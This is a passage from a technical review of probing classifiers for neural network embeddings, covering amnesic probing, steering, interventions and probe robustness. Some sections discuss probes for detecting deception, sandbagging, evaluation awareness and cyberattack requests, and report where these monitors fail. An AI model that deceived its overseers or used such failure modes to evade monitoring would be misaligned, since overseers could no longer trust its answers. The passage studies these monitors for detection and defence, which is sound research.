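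With one type of network, the probe reached 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Much of the information the probe read out came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and nearly equal.

In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, and a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller embeddings retained less of this useless information.

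A network can carry a property that its task does not need, and its output might still depend on that property. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences had no reason to make its answers independent of tense, so a present-tense sentence might change them. Testing this requires changing the embedding and measuring the effect on the output.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, whose own task is to predict words. They tested six properties, such as part of speech, in four steps:

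1. Use INLP to delete the property from the embeddings.
2. Let BERT predict words from the edited embeddings.
3. Delete the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, the first deletion is no evidence that BERT uses the property.
4. Give the model the true value of the deleted property and retrain its output layer. If accuracy does not recover, the deletion also removed other information.

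The table gives results for the last layer, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its initial accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
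| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than guessing, but deleting that information did not reduce word accuracy. Deleting information about named entities, such as people and places, reduced word accuracy by eleven points, although the probe for them was only seven points more accurate than guessing. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but phrase starts are a clear example of readable information that made no difference at this layer.

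BERT is trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with hidden words, deleting information about phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7. BERT may use the information in those layers and leave a trace that a probe can still read in the last layer.

The results for grammatical relations are less convincing. When words were hidden, deleting either grammatical relations or random directions left essentially nothing of the embedding, and BERT's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% in both cases. The comparison therefore cannot show whether BERT uses grammatical relations to fill in a blank.

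INLP's tendency to delete too much affects amnesic probing more widely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method based on group means. In two of three cases, random deletion did more damage than INLP, which under the third step means no evidence of use. This did not happen with the other two methods. All three remove only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the twelve parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points.

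### Tests on newer models

Recent experiments have found the same mismatch in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images, could perfectly distinguish two kinds of task at all 32 layers because the tasks used different words. Interventions had their effect mainly around layer 5, so the probe's accuracy did not help identify where to intervene.

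A probe's accuracy can understate or overstate how much a model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and swapped embeddings between images to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, swapping the embeddings of patches that contained objects changed the count, even though a probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the last layers, a probe could decode the count from these embeddings accurately, but swapping them had little effect, apparently because the model had stopped passing information from the patches to the summary token that produces its answer.

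#### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to label factual statements true or false, under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, known as features, out of 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

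w·z ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Next they removed sixteen features at a time from the embedding and counted how many answers changed.

| How the team chose the sixteen features | Answers that changed |
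|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13.0% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's actual score | 17.6% |
| At random | 1.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first two rows. Part of the gap results from their method, since they chose the shared features for their influence on the output. It narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

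The third row points to a different conclusion. The team chose those features by how active each one is as well as how closely it aligns with the probe's weights, without using any information about the model's answers. Yet removing them changed the most answers. The probe was therefore reading features that the model uses, but its raw weights were a poor guide to which ones. A feature can align well with the weights and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active.

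#### When steering fails

Many studies *steer* a model by adding a probe's direction to its embeddings and checking whether its behaviour changes, but this often fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried 29 steering configurations on language models answering medical questions but could not correct errors that were readable from the embeddings. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could detect whether a gain or loss Gemma was processing had already been cashed in, even with new prompts, but steering along that direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

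Such failures do not establish that the model does not use the property, because the probe may have supplied the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the year the model gives. If a probe's direction fails to change the year there, the probe has found the wrong direction. According to the paper's subtitle, the problem is training probes without a penalty on large weights. That fits the earlier two-feature example, where steering along the unpenalized weights would also change x₂, which is unrelated to ship type. With a strong penalty, the weights approach the activation pattern, and steering along that pattern would leave x₂ unchanged.

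The activation pattern is not always the better choice. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), the difference between class means failed to steer a model toward what a user had meant, but probe weights succeeded. The team changed the layer at the same time, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

A steering experiment should therefore include a case in which steering ought to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included such a case, trying to steer a model toward a different answer at the point where the model states its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the team called the steering results uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion from them.

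### A pragmatic standard

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another. Harding avoids settling this by proposing criteria that many theories share. An embedding represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the embedding can misrepresent the property. The last criterion is meant to explain errors. In the "waltzes" example, one would edit the embedding so that it indicates a noun and see whether the model then accepts the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general.

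In practice, many researchers accept a pattern as a representation if a probe can decode it reliably and changing it changes behaviour as expected. The effect has to match expectations because almost any large change to an embedding affects the output. The network trained on Othello games meets this standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing the network's internal record of the board changes its predicted moves systematically and predictably. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, measures whether the effect is as expected by comparing the model's actions after steering with its actions when the input changes correspondingly.

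The standard is pragmatic. A pattern counts as a representation if treating it as one helps to predict and control the model, whether or not the model would ordinarily use the pattern that way.

### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output equals the value of the third.

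Suppose x is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. An experimenter suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries x. To test this, they replace the embedding's component along that direction with the component from an input of 3, where the units are (3, 0, 3). The sum of the first two units rises from 1 to 3, which adds 1 to each. The units become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for an input of 3, so the experimenter seems to have found where the network stores x. But the edit changed the output by activating the second unit, which is zero for every real input.

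Fully replacing the first two units shows the mistake, because it gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The same check matters in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing one direction in a layer's output reduced the model's preference for one name over another by 46.7%, while replacing that layer's whole output changed it by only 8%. The paper also notes Wu and colleagues' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

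Interventions can also push embeddings outside their usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods do this in practice. They also built a small circuit with two classes, A and B, and added the difference between the class means to B's embeddings to turn them into A's. This gave a feature that is otherwise always 0 or 1 a value of −0.5. The decision changed to A, but for that input it changed only through a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. Difference-of-means steering can therefore push embeddings outside their usual range even though the difference correctly describes how the classes differ.

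An edit that pushes an embedding outside its usual range is harmless if later layers do not respond to the change. But an edit that seems harmless with one prompt may alter the answer with another, and nobody can test every prompt. Grant and colleagues trained interventions to keep embeddings closer to natural ones, which reduced the problem without lowering the success rate. They caution that this does not rule out hidden pathways.

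Even when an intervention has a real effect, it may show only that the model could use the information. In *They Infer What You Meant*, what the user wanted could be read from the model's embeddings, but the model's answers often didn't reflect it. Adding the corresponding direction made the answers match what the user wanted, which shows that later layers can act on the information but not that they normally do.

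### Borrowed models

BEATS poses a different problem because it never outputs a ship type, so it has no behaviour concerning the target that an experimenter could change. One could erase ship type from a middle layer and check whether BEATS gets worse at its own training task, but the result would not help an engineer who wants to recognise ships. Baker and colleagues accept that someone who transfers a model to a new domain can disregard how the original model used its information.

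Harding's framework can also be applied to BEATS and the probe together, because it divides any system into a part that produces the embedding and a part that turns it into an output. BEATS is then the first part, the probe is the second, and ship recognition is the task. "Use" means use by this combined system, so whether the embedding represents ship type depends on the probe. If one probe relies on engine noise and another on the season, the same embedding represents ship type in the first system but not in the second.

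Showing that the probe uses something is trivial at the layer where it reads the embedding, because its weights determine exactly how each change to the embedding affects the logits. Changing the sound is more informative. One could keep a ship's noise, replace the background with that of another recording, and see whether the predicted ship type stays the same. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* calls a property "strongly decodable" only if a probe passes this kind of test without retraining.

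One can also delete the nuisance from the embeddings and count how many of an existing probe's predictions change. In the two-feature example, deleting the recording direction (1, 1) would change almost none of the predictions of the probe that learned to cancel the recording effect. It would change about two in five predictions of the probe trained on one tug recording and one tanker recording, which shows how much that probe depended on the recording.

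### Which claims need a causal test

Claims about what other people can do with an embedding do not need a causal test. If a probe identifies the hospital from stored embeddings of new patients, those embeddings reveal the hospital, whether or not the network used that information. Ravichander and colleagues make the same exception for reusing embeddings in a later task. Similarly, a probe that warns of false statements needs to keep working when conditions change, but it does not need to read the cause of the falsehood.

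Claims about why a model gave an answer, or what it would do if its embeddings were different, do need a causal test. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show what different kinds of evidence can support. Predicting refusals from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer produces more refusals, that shows the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer contains *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to get around refusal.

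The claim that a ship probe suppresses recording conditions is also causal, but it is about the probe, not BEATS. It implies that the probe's output would stay the same if the recorder or background changed but the ship did not.

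## Do probes still work when recording or prompting conditions change?

A probe can depend almost entirely on the recorder and still score nearly perfectly on new recordings. Take another embedding with two features:

x₁ = y + e₁

x₂ = r + e₂

The target y is again +1 for a tug and −1 for a tanker. The noise terms e₁ and e₂ have variances of 4 and 1, respectively. The recorder adds an offset r to the second feature, with r = +3 on device A and r = −3 on device B. In the training data, device A recorded all the tugs and device B all the tankers, so r always equals 3y.

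The class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1/4, 3), and the probe's score is

0.25x₁ + 3x₂

For a tug in the training conditions, this score has a mean of 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 and a variance that is also 9.25. The mean is about three standard deviations above zero, so the probe is right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose both devices record both types of ship equally often. A tug on device B has a mean score of 0.25 − 9 = −8.75, so the probe almost always calls it a tanker. The probe still gets nearly every tug on A and tanker on B right, but it gets nearly every other ship wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A probe that used only x₁ would be right 69% of the time in both situations.

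Here x₁ contains no recording effect to cancel, unlike in the earlier two-feature example. x₂ helps only because recording device and ship type are correlated in these clips. Adding more clips with the same correlation would leave the weights unchanged. Balanced data, the remedy in last-layer retraining, would bring the weight on x₂ to zero and the accuracy to 69%, which is how well this embedding identifies ship type without help from the recording device.

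### Which test sets reveal the failure

| Test data | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Random clips from the training recordings | 99.9% |
| New recordings, with A still recording tugs and B tankers | 99.9% |
| A new device with an offset of +3 that recorded only tugs | 99.9% |
| A new device with an offset of +3 that recorded both types | 50% |

As with the summer tugs and winter tankers, a grouped split by recording does not help, and a split by device does not always help. The test data must contain combinations of ship and recorder that are absent from the training data. In the last row, changing the threshold would not fix the probe, because its AUROC is only 0.55, compared with 0.76 for x₁ alone.

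Grouped splits are still necessary because of a separate problem with random splits, which can put near-duplicates in both the training and the test data. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) used frozen image features to detect leukaemia. A tree-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 when each patient's images were kept on one side of the split. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control probe that should have failed scored close to 1.0 because short or formulaic answers from a language model had produced identical vectors, and copies had ended up in both the training and the test data.

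The size of the problem is hard to predict. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to read, at each position in a long sequence, what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden process generating it. Neighbouring positions have similar answers, so a random split can inflate the score. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² was 0.986 with a random split and 0.970 when training and test positions came from separate stretches. For one slowly changing process, however, it fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

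Harder splits usually change several conditions at once. *Neuroprobe* (2025), a benchmark of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, tests probes on another part of the same film, on another film with the same person, and on other people. A drop in performance on other people may come from differences in the person, the film or the position of the electrodes.

For language models, as for the instrument classifiers, the closest equivalent to a new harbour is a new dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out one whole dataset at a time. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the embeddings with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could have learned to recognise the datasets instead of the harm.

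Where possible, random assignment is better than any split. *Excess Separability* tested probes meant to detect whether a language model had seen a text in training. When the seen texts were older than the unseen ones, a classifier with no access to the model separated them with a balanced accuracy of about 0.855. In another dataset, researchers had chosen at random which items to include in training, and the same kind of classifier scored about 0.51. A team recording ships can't randomly assign their types, but if it has several hydrophones, it could rotate the hydrophones between sites.

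### Prompt format in place of the recorder

Prompt format can be a nuisance factor, just as the recorder can. Several groups have used linear probes as evidence of *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. But test prompts usually look like exam questions and ordinary prompts look like chat, so the probes may be detecting format instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by collecting prompts for all four combinations. The structured test prompts were multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems from well-known benchmarks. The casual ordinary prompts were messages that people had sent to a chatbot, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length. A language model rewrote some of these messages as benchmark questions to make the structured ordinary prompts. The casual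 test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark.

The table shows the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests. The standard probe was trained only on structured test prompts and casual ordinary prompts, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
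| Test, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rewritten as structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected the format. Formal style does not explain the result, because rewriting ordinary messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the purpose of the prompt, but the data do not establish this. Crossing format with purpose removed format as a confound, but purpose was still confounded with source. All the ordinary prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of chats, and the test prompts came from other sources, so a probe could score well by recognising what chatbot users tend to ask about. Apart from 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, the paired probe was tested only on held-out prompts from the same sources. It classified none of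 the 920 as tests.

A similar problem affects *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026). Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and reached 100% accuracy. They then subtracted whatever they could predict from a question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the original score was due entirely to format.

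But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the source and reasoning labels were equivalent. Subtracting each source's average embedding gives all three types the same mean, and by the LEACE theorem a linear probe then cannot learn to distinguish them. The score would have collapsed even if the model had represented the three types perfectly. These benchmarks therefore cannot separate reasoning from format. Separating them would take several kinds of reasoning in the same format, preferably from several sources.

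### When two labels always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) examines how probes for truth are affected when two possible labels always agree, a condition the paper calls *perfect aliasing*. In the main experiment, a language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

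The argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher trains a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies.
2. In these conversations the true bit always equals the answer that the task prescribes. A list of labels for "truth" and a list for "prescribed answer" would be identical.
3. Training uses nothing but the embeddings and the labels, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would have exactly the same weights.
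4. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. A probe that follows the truth then has an AUROC near 1 for truth, and a probe that follows the prescribed answer has one near 0.
5. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. On rival trials, the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer therefore always add up to 1.

When a truth probe scores below chance on a model that is deceiving, it may therefore be accurately decoding the prescribed answer rather than the truth. The low score doesn't prove that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

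Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same embeddings, so the true bit was still linearly readable.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the mixed probes had 700 training examples, including labelled rival trials, while the ally probes had only about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so the exact benefit of separating the labels is unknown. But the smaller training set is unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.006. Too few examples would normally push a probe toward 0.5, and this probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Another 350 ally conversations would also have left the two labels impossible to tell apart.

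*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also suggests that more data of the same kind does little for transfer. With one to ten examples of spam email, adding many ordinary emails to the training set raised AUROC by about 0.045 on similar emails but by only 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 spam examples, it lowered AUROC on text messages by 0.011. Using a language model to expand the set of spam examples tenfold or more made probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated text.

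When two properties share the same training labels, what a probe learns also depends on how the model represents them. Two other models in Jayabahu's study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their ally conversations had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials, although the training labels were just as ambiguous.

The successful probes may just read a copy of the bit, because the prompt states it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 in that version and later reached 1.000, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Direct copying is therefore unlikely in the harder version, but Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably on it.

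### Lie detectors and the properties they follow

Real training sets for lie detectors contain several such associations. Models usually give true answers when they follow instructions, and true answers are usually more probable than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) broke these associations one at a time.

They first asked three language models questions about established facts, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely as the character. The prompt alone therefore revealed which answers were false, so they also placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

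Three further tests pair truth with the opposite of another property. In the compliance test, for example, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that tracks compliance will rank the wrong answer higher. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make false answers more probable. In the persona test, a character privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to express it. The table gives AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for four earlier probes and the team's own, listed by training data.

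| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
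| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements of fact, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes that still worked under the shared character prompt were both trained on data in which the prompt did not predict the label. The two that fell below chance were trained on honest and dishonest instructions, which did predict the label. But all four failed the compliance test, so even the probes whose training prompts did not predict the label were sensitive to obedience.

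The probe in the last row was trained on the same kind of factual statements as the one above it, plus questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. For those questions, the false answer follows the instruction and is also the more probable one. The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising, since its training data had already separated truth from both. Its score of 0.976 with characters is better evidence that it generalizes, because its training data contained no characters.

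There must be other confounded properties, because in Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues do not know what the probe was detecting. When a model plays a character, they chose to define lies by what the normal assistant believes. A probe that classifies a flat-earther character's claims as true could be a poor lie detector by this standard but a good probe for what the character believes.

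#### When a conversation changes the probe's answer

A single conversation can reverse how a truth probe ranks correct and incorrect answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the probe ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. This suggested that the probe detected which answer was appropriate in the conversation, much as Jayabahu's ally probes did.

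The team therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data with the factual labels unchanged. The new probe passed that test, but its ranking of answers reversed again in long conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described the powers of chakras. The reversal affected only questions about the conversation's topic, and the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause the reversal, while a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

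Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation changes, so the model may now represent the false claims as true. But the training data still did not separate "true" from "true according to the character the model is playing", so the probe may have read the character's view from the start. Training a probe on both the original data and these conversations could distinguish the two explanations. If that probe can learn to read the facts both before and after the reversal, the model still represents them somewhere.

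### Long prompts

Probes sometimes fail under new conditions because of how they combine many embeddings. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000, mostly computer code with a request added. The table compares several ways of combining the embeddings.

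| Method | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, several turns | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Learned token weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned token weights, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
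| Learned weights in ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Long prompts reduced probe performance the most because they dilute the request, just as the 729 image patches diluted the small shape. A 100-token request is only one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but the maximum tends to rise by chance as the number of tokens grows. If the scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of a thousand would average about 3.2 and the largest of a million about 4.9. A threshold chosen on short prompts is therefore too low for long ones. The highest running average raised false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

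Training on long prompts worked well but took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones. The windowed method came close using only short training prompts. Its weighted error across all the tests was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for long-prompt training and 6.18% for averaging linear scores. The error bars are wide, and the differences between the best methods fall within them. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs reached 2.53%.

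Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The probe trained with long prompts missed 29% of the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the whole text, missed 13.5%, so part of the difficulty lies in the task or its labels. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable way of combining tokens and varied training data to transfer broadly.

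### Missing information or a badly chosen direction

When a probe fails in new conditions, a few labelled examples from those conditions can help to show why:

| What works in the new conditions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old probe with a new threshold | All the scores have shifted together |
| One probe trained on old and new conditions | A shared direction exists, but the old training data did not single it out |
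| Only a probe trained on the new conditions | The target now changes the embedding in a different way |
| No probe | The information is missing, or the probe cannot reach it |

A shift in the threshold is the mildest of these failures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four families of models and applied them to later versions of the same models. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but AUROC stayed about the same. A direction 35 degrees off still captures 82% of the movement along the original. But the threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another, and on independent prompts the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Probes can also keep working when the wording changes substantially. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen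 probe for a model's mistakes about which item belongs to whom continued to outperform the model's own confidence in all six models tested, whether the names, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed.

The best evidence for a badly chosen direction comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on one about deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained on each new dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing embeddings, reached 0.87 to 0.95.

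They then looked for components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer to a new dataset. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from that dataset. With 8 to 15 components, the probes performed nearly as well as those trained on the new data. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance.

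The same number of highest-variance components did far worse on these two datasets, so variance did not predict which components would transfer. The original probe's weights did not predict this either, because the components it relied on most were mostly those that failed to transfer. This differs from the Waterbirds results, where high-variance directions were the main problem.

The search used labels from the new data, so its results are an upper bound on what someone without such labels could achieve. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without those labels, using a language model to judge from the examples at both ends of each component whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Training on the 19 best-rated components raised AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

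A high score from a newly trained probe is weaker evidence that the information was there all along, because the new data may have its own confounded cues. The component search is more convincing because the role-playing data still determined the weights. However, the new labels determined which components those weights could use, so confounded cues in the new data could still affect the result.

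Jayabahu's comparison of prompts avoids this difficulty by holding the embeddings fixed. Llama-3.1-8B played the secret-bit game with 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on the ally conversations of each variant, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and kept unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on the rival trials of every variant. For one variant, the new probe and the unchanged one were both perfect on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The embeddings certainly contained the information, and the two probes differed only in direction.

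Training a new probe sometimes works better than reusing an old one unchanged. Jayabahu took mixed probes from the game in which the bit was stated and applied them to the version in which the model had to infer it. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. The two tasks seem to have needed different directions.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found signs of the same problem on a larger scale. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and tested them on increasingly different datasets. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 for a random one. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on data like its training data, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 after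 training on a single dataset from a different task. The same type of probe on the last layer scored 0.54, 0.26 and 0.18 in these three conditions. The probability the model gave to its answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three.

For long answers, the middle-layer probe dropped from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains but its relation to the embedding changes. That is plausible, but separate probes for each dataset cannot rule out a shared direction. Training one probe on all the datasets together would test this more directly. Part of the drop came from the measure of correctness. The same probe retained 24–42% of its original score on long answers when a language model judged correctness, compared with 9–38% under an automatic consistency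 measure.

Models may represent truth along both shared and task-specific directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the weights of truth probes from different tasks mostly had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, and concluded that each task has its own direction. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, random directions have similarities of around 0.02, so 0.4 would be considerable overlap. As with the loudness probes, comparing weights may also understate how much the probes agree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a general direction alongside domain-specific ones. It also found that a cosine similarity adjusted for how the embeddings vary predicted how well probes would transfer, with an R² of at least 0.95.

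*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that a probe keeps its accuracy if the probe and the target depend only on the same part of the embedding space and the data are distributed there as they were in training, even if everything else changes arbitrarily. In the tug and tanker example, a probe restricted to x₁ would keep its 69% on any recorder for a similar reason. The theorem does not help to find x₁ when x₂ fits every training example better.

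One approach is to use other data to choose which directions the probe can read, before training it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as characters such as a fact-checker, a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and averaged the embeddings for each character. They then trained deception probes on only the embedding's positions along the three main directions in which the characters differed. These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, but some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. The approach also helped with sycophancy, although some of those test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, too few to rely much on any single gain.

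## What does removing a nuisance cost, and what does it leave behind?

Erasing a nuisance from the embeddings is simplest when the nuisance is unrelated to the target, but probes are most likely to fail when the two are associated. In that case, removal tends to delete some information about the target too, and often leaves some information about the nuisance behind.

### Mistaking the target for the nuisance

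Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP, which deletes the weights of one nuisance probe after another, can go wrong even under very favourable conditions. They assume that:

- some features respond to the nuisance and the others only to the target;
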